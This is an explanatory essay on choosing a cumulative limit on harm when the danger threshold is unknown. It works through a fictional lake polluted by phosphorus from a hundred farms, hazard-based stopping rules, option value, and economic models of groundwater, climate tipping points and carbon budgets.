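# Setting a limit on cumulative harm when the dangerous threshold is unknown

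## Totals, thresholds and what can be unknown about them

Cumulative harm builds up from many contributions, most of them too small to notice one at a time. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is the best-known case, and phosphorus in lakes is a smaller one that is easier to follow. Sometimes the damage grows roughly in step with the total. In other systems it stays slight until the total reaches a certain level, the *threshold*, and then becomes abrupt, severe or hard to reverse. A *cumulative limit* is a cap on the total from all contributors over time, and people usually set one in the hope of staying below a threshold. When the threshold is known, setting and keeping the limit is mostly a matter of arithmetic and enforcement. Often, though, nobody knows where the threshold is, and sometimes nobody knows whether one exists.

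### A lake and a hundred farms

In this example, a hundred farms surround a shallow lake. They spread manure and fertiliser, and rain washes some of the phosphorus into the lake, where it feeds algae. The water stays clear for years. Then, at some total between 50 and 100 tonnes of phosphorus, it turns murky and the plants on the bottom disappear. The tonnages are fictional, but the lake's behaviour is based on decades of research, much of it by the Dutch ecologist Marten Scheffer and the American lake scientist Stephen Carpenter.

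Phosphorus is the *control variable* here, the measured quantity that a regulator limits. Algae also need nitrogen, so this choice is debatable. Schindler (2012), in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, concluded that cutting phosphorus is the only method with proven success, and he blamed some of the confusion on short experiments that added nutrients to bottles instead of whole lakes. Later data also support the choice of phosphorus. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, compared nutrients with chlorophyll, a pigment used to measure algae, in shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. In the 99 lakes with enough data for five-year averages, phosphorus accounted for about 83% of the variation in chlorophyll and nitrogen for about 69%.

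The example is simplified, because real lakes lose phosphorus through their outflow and to the sediment. Lake scientists therefore usually state the critical load as a rate, per day or per year. "Total" here means the phosphorus that has gone in and not left. Running totals still matter in real lakes, because phosphorus builds up on land before it reaches the water. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999) simulated this path in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, with phosphorus moving from agriculture into upland soils.

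The sudden turn comes from feedback that helps each state of the lake, clear or murky, to keep itself going. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how plants in a clear lake hold the sediment in place, take up nutrients from the water and shelter the tiny animals that graze on algae. In a murky lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Waves and foraging fish stir up the bare mud, and fish eat most of the grazers.

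Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, put this into a single equation for *x*, the phosphorus suspended in the water as algae:

dx/dt = a − bx + r · xᵖ / (xᵖ + hᵖ)

Here *a* is the phosphorus load entering the lake and *b* is the rate at which the lake gets rid of phosphorus. The last term is recycling inside the lake, which stays small while *x* is well below *h* and then rises, more steeply for larger *p*. Suppose *r* and *h* are 1, *p* is 2 and *b* is 0.6, and the load rises slowly from zero. The phosphorus in the water, *x*, reaches about 0.41 as the load approaches 0.1021. Just past that load the clear-water equilibrium no longer exists, and *x* climbs to about 1.02, two and a half times as high. The last small increase in load causes this large change only because earlier increases brought the lake to the threshold.

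### Why the lake does not clear the way it clouded

In the same equation, the load has to fall to about 0.09 to restore the clear water, not just slightly below 0.1021. Ecologists call this *hysteresis*. The system switches forward at one level and back at a lower one, and in between its state depends on its history. How bad the hysteresis is depends on *b*, the rate at which the lake sheds phosphorus. With *b* above roughly 0.65, the lake responds smoothly and never jumps. Between 0.5 and 0.65 it jumps, and a large enough cut in the load undoes the jump. Below 0.5, even cutting the load to zero does not undo it.

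The gap of 0.09 to 0.10 is narrow because the equation is highly simplified. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* describes a much fuller food-web model, in which both states are possible anywhere between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day. A lake that turned murky at 3.7 would need its load cut by almost two thirds to clear. If the same proportion held in the example, a lake that turned murky at 80 tonnes would clear only once the total had fallen to about 28.

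Scheffer and colleagues show that underwater vegetation in Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands collapsed in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose, and returned only in the 1990s, at a much lower phosphorus concentration than when it collapsed. Scheffer and colleagues also note that deeper lakes may respond smoothly instead. Carpenter (1998) reported that recovery rates vary a great deal between water bodies and that the murky state often persists.

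### A threshold is a fact and a limit is a choice

The amount of phosphorus at which the lake turns is a fact about the lake, whether or not anyone knows it. People choose where to stop adding phosphorus, based on what they want from the lake and how much risk they will accept.

The best limit on pollution can depend on what people value as well as on where the threshold lies. *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, by Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, analyses a lake that provides two conflicting services, as a natural resource and as a sink for waste. Lecture slides of the same title give worked numbers for the model. Each community around the lake gains from releasing phosphorus (the logarithm of its own load) and loses from murky water (*c* times *x* squared), so *c* is the weight that people put on clear water. When *c* is 1, the best total load is 0.1, just under the 0.1021 at which the lake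 flips. When *c* is 0.36 or less, the best load lies beyond the flip, so people who care that little about clear water do better, by their own valuation, to let the lake flip. The two cases use the same equation for the lake and differ only in the value of *c*.

A limit at 98% of the threshold makes sense in a model with a known threshold and no disturbances from weather. In practice, as Scheffer and colleagues explain, a rising load makes it easier for a disturbance to collapse a lake, even while the water looks much the same. Gradual changes in the surrounding farmland had made Lake Apopka in Florida vulnerable before a hurricane wiped out its water plants in 1947 and probably triggered its collapse. So even a regulator who knew the exact threshold would have a reason to leave a gap below it, called a *safety margin*, and not knowing the threshold adds another reason.

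### Four kinds of ignorance

*Threshold uncertainty* means not knowing where the threshold lies. It differs from *impact uncertainty*, which means not knowing how bad crossing it would be. A town might know exactly how unpleasant a murky lake is but not whether 60 tonnes would produce one, or the other way round. The term "threshold uncertainty" is used for several situations that call for different responses.

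In the mildest case, the threshold's position is unknown but the probability of each possible position is known. Suppose every position between 50 and 100 tonnes is equally likely. Then a total of 60 tonnes has a 20% chance of having crossed the threshold, and a total of 75 tonnes has a 50% chance. A decision-maker with these numbers can weigh the expected loss against what the farms gain. Reliable probabilities might come from many similar lakes, some of which have already turned.

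Often nobody can defend any particular set of odds, a situation called *ambiguity*. One lake scientist may think the threshold is probably near 50 tonnes while another thinks it is near 100, and the records fit both views. Carpenter (2003), in *Outline of Excellence in Ecology volume for the ECI Prize*, fitted two models to data from a long experiment on a whole lake: a linear model, which could not produce a sudden shift, and one that could. Both fitted reasonably well but predicted very different futures.

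More data would help, but the useful data are dangerous to collect. In Carpenter's simulation of a managed lake, the manager could measure the threshold well by crossing it, but learned little from even fairly risky manipulations on the clear side. Carpenter thought people could get around this problem with lakes because there are many of them. People can experiment on one lake and apply the result to its neighbours, if they are willing to assume that the neighbours are alike. He was pessimistic about systems that exist in a single copy. Watching for *early warning signals*, measurable changes that suggest a threshold is near, has not solved the problem so far. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested a range of these signals on plankton records from nine lakes, and most did no better than chance.

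There may also be no threshold at all. Shallow lakes are the standard example of an ecosystem with two stable states, and even there the evidence is disputed. Capon (2015) reviewed claims about multiple stable states in fresh water and found that the evidence came mainly from shallow temperate lakes and that most studies lacked convincing evidence or suitable data. The strongest challenge comes from Davidson and colleagues, who simulated lakes with and without two stable states to learn what patterns each would produce. If there are two states, averaging over more years should separate the lakes into two groups, and a single line relating nutrients to algae should fit no better. In the real lakes, the line fitted better as the averages lengthened. For the lakes with five-year averages, phosphorus explained 83% of the variation, up from 70% on single-year data, and no second group appeared.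 They concluded that shallow lakes generally respond to nutrients gradually, with a lag.

O'Brien and colleagues reached an intermediate result. They analyzed the plant and animal plankton of nine lakes separately, giving eighteen cases, and classed four as true critical transitions, meaning jumps between alternative stable states. However, a more recent review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, still treats shallow lakes as the canonical tipping system. It cites a sediment record in which a lake flickered between clear and murky for years before the final shift.

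The dispute is partly about what counts as proof. Scheffer and colleagues wrote in 2001 that a large observed jump does not establish two stable states, since a system with only one can also respond steeply. They put more weight on repeated shifts combined with known feedbacks and a plausible model. Later monitoring has weakened one piece of their evidence, experiments in which managers removed most of the fish and the water cleared. According to Davidson and colleagues, such lakes turn murky again within five to ten years wherever nutrients stay high. Their own test is also limited, because when they narrowed the data to the middle range of nutrients, where two states would be most likely, only 27 lakes had five-year averages, and the fits were weaker. Sharp, two-state lakes seem to be less common than textbooks suggest, though some lakes do seem to jump. There is still a case for a limit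 in a lake without a threshold, because more phosphorus still means more algae, but there is no special reason to stop short of one particular total.

Finally, a lake may have crossed its threshold already without showing it. If the total stands at 75 tonnes and the water is clear, the threshold must lie between 75 and 100 only if a crossing shows promptly. Davidson and colleagues cite delays of 10 to 15 years before fish and underwater plants respond to a change in nutrients. Lake Mendota in Wisconsin has a different and possibly longer delay, because so much phosphorus sits in the farm soils around it. UW–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005) quotes Carpenter as saying that a shift to an extremely degraded state "could occur even if we shut off the phosphorus tomorrow". Clear water is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to continue, or even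 that stopping now would be enough.

### Why the cap has to be on the total

A limit on each farm, the obvious rule for a regulator, does not by itself cap the total phosphorus in a lake. If a hundred farms each release their full allowance of 100 kilograms a year, 10 tonnes enter the lake annually. If none of it leaves, the total reaches 50 tonnes after five years and 100 after ten. Halving the allowance only doubles the time taken to reach each total. If the lake flushes some phosphorus out, a low enough allowance could hold the total steady, but it would rise again if fifty more farms opened, even if every farm kept within its allowance.

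Asking whether a given farm does any harm doesn't help either. With the threshold equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 tonnes, a particular 100 kilograms has a 1 in 500 chance of pushing the lake past it. A rule against releases that are harmful on their own would allow nearly all of them, and together they would push the lake past the threshold. The harm is *diffuse*, meaning that it consists of contributions that are each too small to matter or be noticed alone.

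Rules for one class of contributor have the same weakness. In 2004 the city of Madison banned chemical phosphorus in lawn products. A year later, UW–Madison reported that farmers around Lake Mendota were still applying it to soils that already held a reserve. Limits on individual farms can protect a lake if somebody first sets a cap on the total and then divides it into shares, with a rule for newcomers.

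### Three terms from game theory

A cap on the total also creates a problem between the farms, since each would prefer the others to cut. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has standard names for such situations.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It need not be good for anyone. In the shallow-lake model, communities that act separately each count only the damage to themselves, so at a Nash equilibrium they release more phosphorus than they would under joint management.

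A *prisoner's dilemma* is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Suppose that two farms can each cut their runoff at a cost of 3, and that each cut improves the water, which is worth 2 to each farm. Cutting leaves a farm 1 worse off whatever its neighbour does, so neither cuts, although both would be 1 better off if both did.

Here, a *coordination game* is one in which cooperating is each player's best choice if the others cooperate too. Suppose cutting still costs each farm 3, but the lake stays clear only if both farms cut, and a clear lake is worth 5 to each. A farm that expects its neighbour to cut gains 2 by cutting as well, while a farm that expects its neighbour not to cut would lose 3 by cutting. Both cutting and neither cutting are therefore Nash equilibria.

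## How one decision-maker chooses a limit

Suppose one owner holds all hundred farms and bears the whole cost if the lake turns murky. There is then no conflict between farms, and the owner only has to decide how much phosphorus to let into the lake before stopping. Economists have studied problems of this form since the 1970s, mostly for minerals, groundwater and carbon dioxide.

### From a cliff to a slope

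If the owner knows that the lake turns at 75 tonnes, every tonne up to that point carries no risk, but the next one brings the whole loss. The owner therefore stops just short of 75 tonnes, however large the loss would be. *Endangered aquifers* (Tsur and Zemel, 2002) proves this for groundwater that seawater may spoil. A manager who knows the critical water level never crosses it, so the best plan is the same whether the damage would be mild or total.

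Suppose again that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 tonnes, so each tonne in that range starts with a 2% chance of crossing it. If crossing costs as much as 20 tonnes bring in, the expected cost of each tonne is 2% of that, or what 0.4 tonnes bring in. Uncertainty about the threshold spreads the expected loss across the whole range, and each extra unit has an expected cost equal to the loss times the chance that this unit crosses the threshold.

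That chance changes as the total grows. If 80 tonnes have gone in and the water is still clear, the threshold must lie in the remaining 20 tonnes, so the next tonne has a 1 in 20 chance of crossing it. The *hazard* is this chance that the next unit crosses the threshold, given that no earlier unit has. Write F(x) for the probability that the threshold lies at or below x, and f(x) for the probability per tonne that it lies right at x. The lake survives to x with probability 1 − F(x), so the hazard is

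h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x))

In the example, f is 1/50 and 1 − F is (100 − x)/50, so the hazard is 1/(100 − x). It is 2% per tonne at 50 tonnes, 4% at 75 and 10% at 90. It rises even though all positions were equally likely at the start, because fewer of them remain as x grows.

### The stopping rule

Let each tonne be worth *b* to the farms and let crossing cost *D*. Assume that a crossing shows at once and that the farms then stop for good. (If it shows only later, they carry on past the threshold without knowing, and the calculation changes.)

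Consider an owner who plans to stop at X tonnes and wonders whether to add one more to the plan. The farms will use that extra tonne only if the lake survives to X, so its expected benefit is b times 1 − F(X). It also raises the chance of a crossing by f(X), at an expected cost of D times f(X). Adding tonnes pays as long as the benefit is larger. Setting the two equal and dividing by 1 − F(X) gives the stopping rule:

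b = D · h(X)

The owner stops where the marginal benefit equals the loss times the hazard. With b equal to 1 and the hazard equal to 1/(100 − X), the best limit is 100 − D, or 80 tonnes if D is 20. The expected loss from the next tonne is then 0.67 at 70 tonnes, 1 at 80 and 2 at 90, while its benefit is always 1. If D is 50 or more, the expected loss from the first tonne beyond 50 is at least as large as its benefit, so the owner stops at 50, the highest total that is certainly safe.

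With a limit of 80 tonnes, the lake has a 60% chance of turning before the total reaches the limit. On average, the farms use 71 tonnes under this plan, and the expected loss from crossing is 12 (60% of 20), which leaves 59. Stopping at 50 leaves 50, and planning to go to 100 leaves 55. A limit this risky can be the best choice only because a loss of 20 is small next to what the farms earn. Anyone who finds the risk outrageous probably thinks a clear lake is worth more than 20. If the loss D is 45, the limit is 55 tonnes and the chance of crossing is 10%.

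The rule works without further checks when the hazard keeps rising. But if the owner knows only that the threshold is near either 55 or 95 tonnes, the hazard peaks early and then drops. Stopping at the first peak may then give up many nearly safe tonnes, so the owner has to compare whole plans.

### How the limit moves with the assumed distribution

The limits below all follow from the same rule, with each tonne worth 1. In the last two rows, the probability falls or rises in a straight line across the range.

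| Belief about the threshold | Best limit if crossing costs 20 | Best limit if crossing costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 tonnes, all equally likely | 80 | 50 |
| 60 to 90 tonnes, all equally likely | 70 | 60 |
| 50 to 100 tonnes, most likely near 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 50 to 100 tonnes, most likely near 100 | 84 | 68 |

The two lake scientists who disagreed about the threshold would therefore set limits of 60 and 84 tonnes, even if they agreed that crossing it would cause a loss of 20.

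The first two rows have the same average threshold, 75 tonnes. The second has less uncertainty, yet its limit is ten tonnes lower when the loss is 20. This is because the wider range in the first row contains more high values for the threshold, and a small loss makes it worthwhile to gamble on them. When the loss is 60, the second row has the higher limit. In this model, more uncertainty therefore calls for more caution only when the loss is large compared with the range.

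A constant hazard gives a more extreme result. Suppose that every tonne beyond 50 has a 4% chance of crossing the threshold, regardless of how many came before. The average threshold is again 75. If the loss from crossing is 20, the next tonne always adds an expected loss of 0.8, so the owner never stops. If the loss is 30, the expected loss is always 1.2, so the owner never goes beyond 50.

The limit also depends on the chance that the lake has no threshold. Suppose that this chance is one half, that the farms have no use for more than 100 tonnes, and that ordinary damage from algae is negligible. If there is a threshold, it is again equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 tonnes. The owner would use all 100 tonnes if the loss were 20, and would raise the limit from 50 to 90 tonnes if the loss were 60.

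### Eating a cake of unknown size

In 1976 the economist Murray Kemp posed a closely related problem by asking how fast someone should eat a cake of unknown size. The cake stands for an exhaustible resource such as an oil field, and running out is the threshold. *How to eat a cake of unknown size* (Kumar 2005) restated the problem in terms of the hazard. The eater gets less pleasure from each additional bite at a sitting, prefers pleasure now to pleasure later, and gets nothing once the cake is gone.

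An eater who knew the cake's size would eat a little less each day. When the size is unknown and the hazard rises as the cake disappears, it is best to slow down, at least after an initial phase. If the hazard is constant, the best pace is constant too, and if it falls, the best pace eventually speeds up. Kumar considers a rising hazard the natural assumption for a finite stock, since a constant hazard would mean that the chance of running out soon is the same however much has already gone.

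In Kemp's cake problem, uneaten cake is worthless, so the eater has no reason to leave any and only has to decide how fast to eat. A clear lake is worth something, so its owner has a reason to stop polluting it for good, and setting a cumulative limit is mainly a matter of deciding where to stop.

### Why levels already survived count as safe

In a series of papers beginning in the mid-1990s, the economist Yacov Tsur and the physicist Amos Zemel studied where to stop. In their groundwater model, farmers pump from a coastal aquifer, rain refills it, and seawater enters if the water falls below an unknown level. The hazard is f/F because the danger comes from a falling stock instead of a rising total. The stopping condition has the same form as the rule for the lake. Pumping stops when the net gain from pumping one more unit and then holding the level steady equals the damage times the hazard.

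Their work adds an answer for managers who start from different totals. Suppose the lake already holds 90 tonnes, is still clear, and would cost 20 to lose. The owner should stay at 90, even though the rule put the limit at 80. If a crossing shows at once, a lake that is clear at 90 tonnes has its threshold above 90, so staying there carries no risk. Going back to 80 would cost money and make the lake no safer. Adding a tonne would also be a mistake, because it would carry a 10% chance of losing 20. The same argument for staying put applies at any total from 80 upwards.

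Tsur and Zemel call this an equilibrium interval, a range within which the best policy is to keep the water level where it is. A manager who starts above the interval draws the aquifer down to the interval's upper edge, and one who starts below it lets the aquifer refill to the lower edge, which would be the best level if seawater posed no threat. Tsur and Zemel (1996) found the same for air pollution in *Accounting for global warming risks*, where emissions inside the interval should match the rate at which nature removes the gases. Two managers with the same beliefs and values may therefore be right to hold different levels simply because one inherited a higher level.

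The plan to stop at 80 tonnes already accounted for the lake surviving that long, since the hazard of 1 in 20 is the risk to a lake that has survived so far. Its survival is therefore no reason to continue. In the groundwater model, Tsur and Zemel show that a manager who follows the best plan never has a reason to revise it before the seawater comes. If it never comes, the manager never learns whether the level was safe or how much further the pumping could have gone.

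All this assumes that the threshold is a fixed level that only the manager's actions can cross. Where chance events can also trigger the damage, as the hurricane seems to have done at Lake Apopka, a level that caused no damage one year may still lead to it the next. The interval then shrinks to isolated resting points. The added risk usually still calls for restraint, but Tsur and Zemel found an exception when the catastrophe would end all use of the resource and is equally likely at every level. Restraint then does not reduce the risk, so the best plan is to pump faster while the water is still usable.

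### Carbon pricing

The best-known application is to climate policy. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) adds tipping points, which are abrupt and irreversible changes in the climate system, to a numerical model of the economy and the climate. A closely related working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), describes the method in detail. It builds on DICE, a widely used model by the economist William Nordhaus.

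The threshold in the working paper is a level of warming, equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature reached so far, T, and an upper bound of 4.27°C. The hazard per degree is therefore 1/(4.27 − T), the same formula as for the lake. As warming continues without crossing the threshold, the policymaker learns that the levels already passed were safe and that each further tenth of a degree is riskier than the last.

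Lemoine and Traeger calculated the loss from a crossing, rather than assuming a fixed one, by comparing how well the best policy could do before and after it. They tried two kinds of tipping point. In one, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide jumps from 3°C to between 4 and 6°C. In the other, oceans and land take up 25 to 75% less of the gas. Besides the harm they already do, emissions then make a crossing more likely and may do more harm once the climate has tipped. The second effect can also work in reverse. For example, a heavily indebted country that expects creditors to write off part of its debt after a crisis has less reason to avoid the crisis.

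Without tipping points, the best carbon tax for 2015 was near $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The strongest tipping points raised it to $13.50 or $14. Tipping points raised the tax by a larger percentage later in the century, so they reduced warming more than the small 2015 increase suggests. Peak warming fell from 3.3°C to between 2.8 and 3.2°C, depending on the tipping point. Even 2.8°C is a gamble, like the 80-tonne limit, because the paper's assumptions imply a chance of a little under 60% that the threshold lies below it.

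Other models give larger effects. In *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes*, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) let several tipping points interact, which nearly doubled the best current carbon tax and lowered peak warming by about 1°C. *Policy makers should not discount the damages from future climate tipping points* (2015) reports that an uncertain tipping point raised the cost of carbon by 50 to 200%, depending on how much damage the change did and how quickly. In *Climate Tipping Requires Precautionary Accumulation of Capital*, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (2014) got a carbon price of $15 without tipping and either $55 or $71 with it, depending on the hazard they assumed. Tipping points raise the carbon price in all of these models, but the size of the increase varies widely.

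### Holding back until more is known

So far the owner has learned about the threshold only by moving towards it. Other research will often improve the estimate, which is a separate reason to wait. *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) made this case for decisions that cannot be undone. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) presents it in a two-period model. An owner can develop wild land now, or wait and decide later, but nobody can turn developed land back into wilderness.

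Suppose, for illustration, that in the second period developed land is worth 10, while wild land is worth either 0 or 16 with equal odds. Developing now also brings in 2 immediately, for a total of 12. If the owner will learn nothing before the second period, waiting yields at most 10, because the owner must then choose between a certain 10 from developing and an average of 8 from keeping the land wild. If research will settle the value of the wild land before the second period, an owner who waited can keep the land wild if it turns out to be worth 16 and develop it if it turns out to be worth 0. Waiting is then worth 13 on average, which makes it better than developing now.

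The prospect of learning raised the value of waiting from 10 to 13. The value of developing now stayed at 12, because an owner who has already developed can no longer act on what they learn. Fisher and Krutilla call the increase of 3 *option value*. It does not depend on the owner disliking risk.

The same reasoning can justify a temporary limit on the lake. If a survey could locate the threshold exactly, the owner could hold the total at 50 until the results came in, then raise it to just below the threshold. The farms would never cross the threshold and would use 75 tonnes on average, compared with an expected return of 59 without the survey. Waiting is worthwhile if the survey and the delay together cost less than the difference of 16.

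Fisher and Krutilla also explain where the argument can fail. Their proof covers a choice between developing everything and developing nothing, and they report Michael Hanemann's finding that the conclusion need not hold when any amount in between is possible. The proof also assumes that learning does not depend on development. If the owner can learn only by developing, some development may be worthwhile as an experiment, even if it turns out to be an irreversible mistake. That seems a weak reason to add phosphorus to the lake, because Carpenter's simulated manager learned little without crossing the threshold. The case for waiting is stronger where scientists can study sediments or neighbouring lakes, and it disappears if nobody expects to know more later.

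### What if nobody knows the loss or the odds?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows the loss or the distribution that the limit depends on. In the lake example, where all positions of the threshold are equally likely, the best limit is 100 − D, so an error of ten in either the loss or the top of the range moves the limit by ten tonnes. If the threshold cannot lie above 90, for example, the limit for a loss of 20 is 70 instead of 80. The top of the range may be the hardest number to defend, because it describes totals that the lake has never held. Vardas and Xepapadeas (2008), in *Model Uncertainty, Ambiguity and the Precautionary Principle*, argue that ambiguity may describe ecosystems better than known odds do.

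One reply is that any limit rests on some assumption of this kind, stated or not. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 tonnes, a regulator who picks 70 without calculation acts as if the harm from crossing the threshold were 30. Writing the assumption down lets other people dispute it, which is a good reason to do the calculation but not a reason to trust the result.

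Lemoine and Traeger's results support a different reply, that some conclusions hold even when much about the odds is unknown. In *Ambiguous tipping points*, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) found that a policymaker who dislikes unknown probabilities should set a higher carbon tax. Their general theory allows the effect to go either way, however, so this result depends on their climate model and may not carry over to other systems. Another of their papers found that the possibility of a tipping point mattered more for the cost of carbon than ambiguity about where the threshold lies. This reply works better for the direction of policy than for its level, which a cumulative limit has to specify.

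The last reply is to plan for the worst plausible distribution instead of looking for the right one. Vardas and Xepapadeas propose this for managing species, using a rule that picks the plan with the best result under the least favourable probabilities. If the owner of the lake takes both scientists seriously and crossing the threshold causes a loss of 20, the least favourable view is that the threshold is probably near 50, and the limit is 60 tonnes. Because the loss from crossing is so small, this limit gains only about 3 over the optimist's limit of 84 if the pessimist is right, but gives up about 10 if the optimist is right.

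The owner must still decide which distributions are plausible. If every distribution between 50 and 100 tonnes is plausible, the worst one puts the threshold just above 50, and the limit is 50 tonnes whatever the size of the loss. The owner then needs no probabilities, only an estimate of the lowest total at which the lake might turn.

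## When a crossing shows only later

The limit of 80 tonnes assumed that the lake turns as soon as it crosses the threshold. So did the advice to stay at 90 tonnes if the lake is already there and still clear. Real lakes can take years to respond, and even the simple lake equation produces a delay. Suppose the load has stood at 0.10 for a long time and then rises to 0.11, past the threshold of 0.1021. The phosphorus in the water starts at 0.33 and takes about 19 units of time to reach 0.5 and about 50 to pass 1. With no load, the same lake recovers from half of a small disturbance in little more than one unit. For much of the rise, people could easily mistake the change for a run of bad years.

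If the threshold can be crossed without anyone noticing at first, having survived so far does not prove that the current total is safe, and this changes the best limit.

### Loading a lake that may already be lost

The owner of the hundred farms again faces a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 tonnes, and each tonne is worth 1. This time, any damage shows only after the farms have finished. The example also assumes that the farms have no use for more than 100 tonnes, that crossing the threshold causes the same loss, *D*, however far the total goes past it, and that nobody can undo the crossing.

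The owner learns nothing along the way, so the farms will use the whole planned total. Each tonne beyond 50 brings in 1 and adds 2% of *D* to the expected loss. If *D* is 20, the added loss is only 0.4 per tonne, so the best total is 100. The lake is then certain to turn, and the owner nets 80, compared with an expected 68 from stopping at 80 tonnes and 50 from stopping at 50. If *D* is 60, each tonne beyond 50 adds an expected loss of 1.2, which is more than it brings in, so the owner stops at 50.

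After the farms have put in 80 tonnes, if a crossing would show immediately and none has, the next tonne has a 5% chance of causing one. If a crossing shows only later, there is a 60% chance that the lake has already crossed, in which case the next tonne does no further harm. The 5% chance applies only to the other 40%, so the overall chance that the next tonne causes a crossing is 2%. The more the farms have put in, the more likely it is that the lake has already crossed and the next tonne does no further harm.

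Even the cautious answer for *D* = 60 depends on the farms having no use for more than 100 tonnes. Past 100 tonnes, the loss is certain and cannot grow, so each extra tonne adds to the net gain. Farms that could use 110 tonnes would have a net gain of 50 if they accepted the loss of the lake, the same as if they stopped at 50 tonnes. Farms that could use more would do better by accepting the loss.

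### When overshoot matters or the owner can go back

This fatalism depends on damage not growing with overshoot. If damage does grow, a high chance of having already crossed becomes a reason to stop. Suppose crossing does 20 units of damage, plus 2 more for every tonne above the threshold. At a planned total of 65 tonnes, there is a 30% chance that the lake has already crossed, so one more tonne adds 0.6 units of expected damage by worsening an existing overshoot and 0.4 by risking a new crossing. These add up to 1, the tonne's value, so the best limit drops from 100 tonnes to 65.

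Whether the owner can reverse a crossing matters just as much. Suppose the lake holds 90 tonnes, *D* is again a fixed 60, and the owner can save the lake by bringing the total below the threshold before the damage shows. Each tonne removed lowers the expected loss by 1.2. If removal costs 0.5 per tonne, the owner should remove 40 tonnes. If a crossing were visible immediately, the owner should leave all 90 tonnes in the lake.

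How long the owner has to reverse a crossing depends on how quickly the system responds. In the lake equation, after the load rises to 0.11, the owner has about 19 units of time to lower it to 0.10 before the phosphorus in the water reaches 0.5. If the load comes down in that time, the water clears. After that, the lake turns murky even at 0.10, a load it previously tolerated. *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (Ritchie et al., 2025) describes the same effect in the climate, where a system can avoid tipping if the time it spends beyond its threshold is short compared with its own timescale.

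A crossing in a slow system therefore stays hidden for longer, but there is also more time to reverse it. CICERO, a climate research institute in Oslo, gives warm-water coral reefs as an example of a fast system. Their threshold is probably near 1.2°C of warming, within a range of 1 to 1.5°C, and the world has warmed by about 1.4°C. Reefs will not survive on any meaningful scale unless warming falls very quickly towards 1°C or below. Polar ice sheets respond more slowly and may be less sensitive to a temporary overshoot.

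### What past loading still threatens

The report has so far assumed that the owner learns nothing until the end. More often, the damage would appear at some unpredictable time after the crossing, so each year without damage would be some evidence that the threshold had not been crossed. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) analyses this case. In its model, a planner can raise or lower a stock, such as carbon dioxide in the air. Crossing an unknown threshold causes a catastrophe after a random delay, and the planner sees only the catastrophe, not the crossing.

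They define the *legacy of the past* as the probability that past levels have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has arrived:

π = 1 − (1 − F) / p

Here *F* is the probability, judged at the start, that the threshold lies below the highest total so far, and *p* is the probability of seeing no damage up to now. Suppose the lake went from 50 to 75 tonnes in a single season and that damage takes ten years on average to appear, with the same chance of appearing each year. The legacy starts at 50%. If the water is still clear after ten years, *p* is 0.68 and the legacy has fallen to 27%. After thirty years it is about 5%. If two clear lakes have equal totals but one received most of its phosphorus recently, that lake can therefore have a much larger legacy.

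Knowing the total is then not enough to choose a limit. If the best policy is to let the stock rise and then hold it, Liski and Salanié show that the planner stops where

b = λ / (λ + δ) · [(1 − π) · h · D + π · D′]

As before, *b* is the benefit of one more unit, *h* is the hazard and *D* is the damage. *D′* is the extra damage that one more unit would do if a catastrophe is already on its way. The fraction in front makes later damage count for less. In it, λ is the rate at which a triggered catastrophe arrives, and δ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. With no delay, the legacy is zero and the fraction is 1, so the formula reduces to the rule for visible crossings, b = D · h. The figures of 0.4 and 0.6 that set the 65-tonne limit correspond to the two terms in the square brackets.

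How the planner should respond to a larger legacy depends on which of two stock levels is higher. The first is the level at which the planner would stop if nothing had yet been triggered, and the second is the level to aim for if a catastrophe is certain to come. When the damage hardly depends on the stock, cutting back gains little, so the second level is higher. A larger legacy then leads to a higher final stock, because the planner takes the benefits while they last. When the damage rises steeply with the stock, the first level is higher, and a planner with a large enough legacy first cuts the stock to reduce the damage. If no catastrophe occurs, the legacy shrinks and the planner lets the stock rise again.

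Liski and Salanié apply this to a carbon budget, a cap on total emissions, in a simplified model where each tonne has a constant value and adds a constant amount to the damage. If the value outweighs the extra damage (after allowing for delay) and the legacy is above a critical level, the best budget has no upper bound and the catastrophe is certain. If the extra damage outweighs the value and past emissions were already high, the planner with a large legacy removes carbon for a while, then returns to the starting total and stays there. The final budget is therefore no smaller, but the planner uses it later.

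They also suggest that such beliefs might explain why similar countries responded differently to Covid-19. Sweden's lenient policy would fit a belief that a catastrophe was already on its way, and the stricter policies of Finland and Norway would fit the opposite belief. This interpretation is untested. It also assumes that extra infections would have done little to worsen the catastrophe, because in the model's other case the same belief calls for a stricter lockdown.

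In Liski and Salanié's model, the delay has a constant rate, however far the stock has gone past the threshold. They chose this to keep the mathematics manageable. In the lake equation, a larger overshoot brings the change sooner, so a lower total could delay the change as well as limit the damage.

### Danger that keeps building after the total stops

The delay can also come before the trigger. In *Inertia Risk* (Crépin and Nævdal, 2020), the hazard lags behind the physical quantity that people control. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019) describes their climate example, in which a changed temperature builds up environmental stress that can set off a catastrophe even after the temperature has stabilised.

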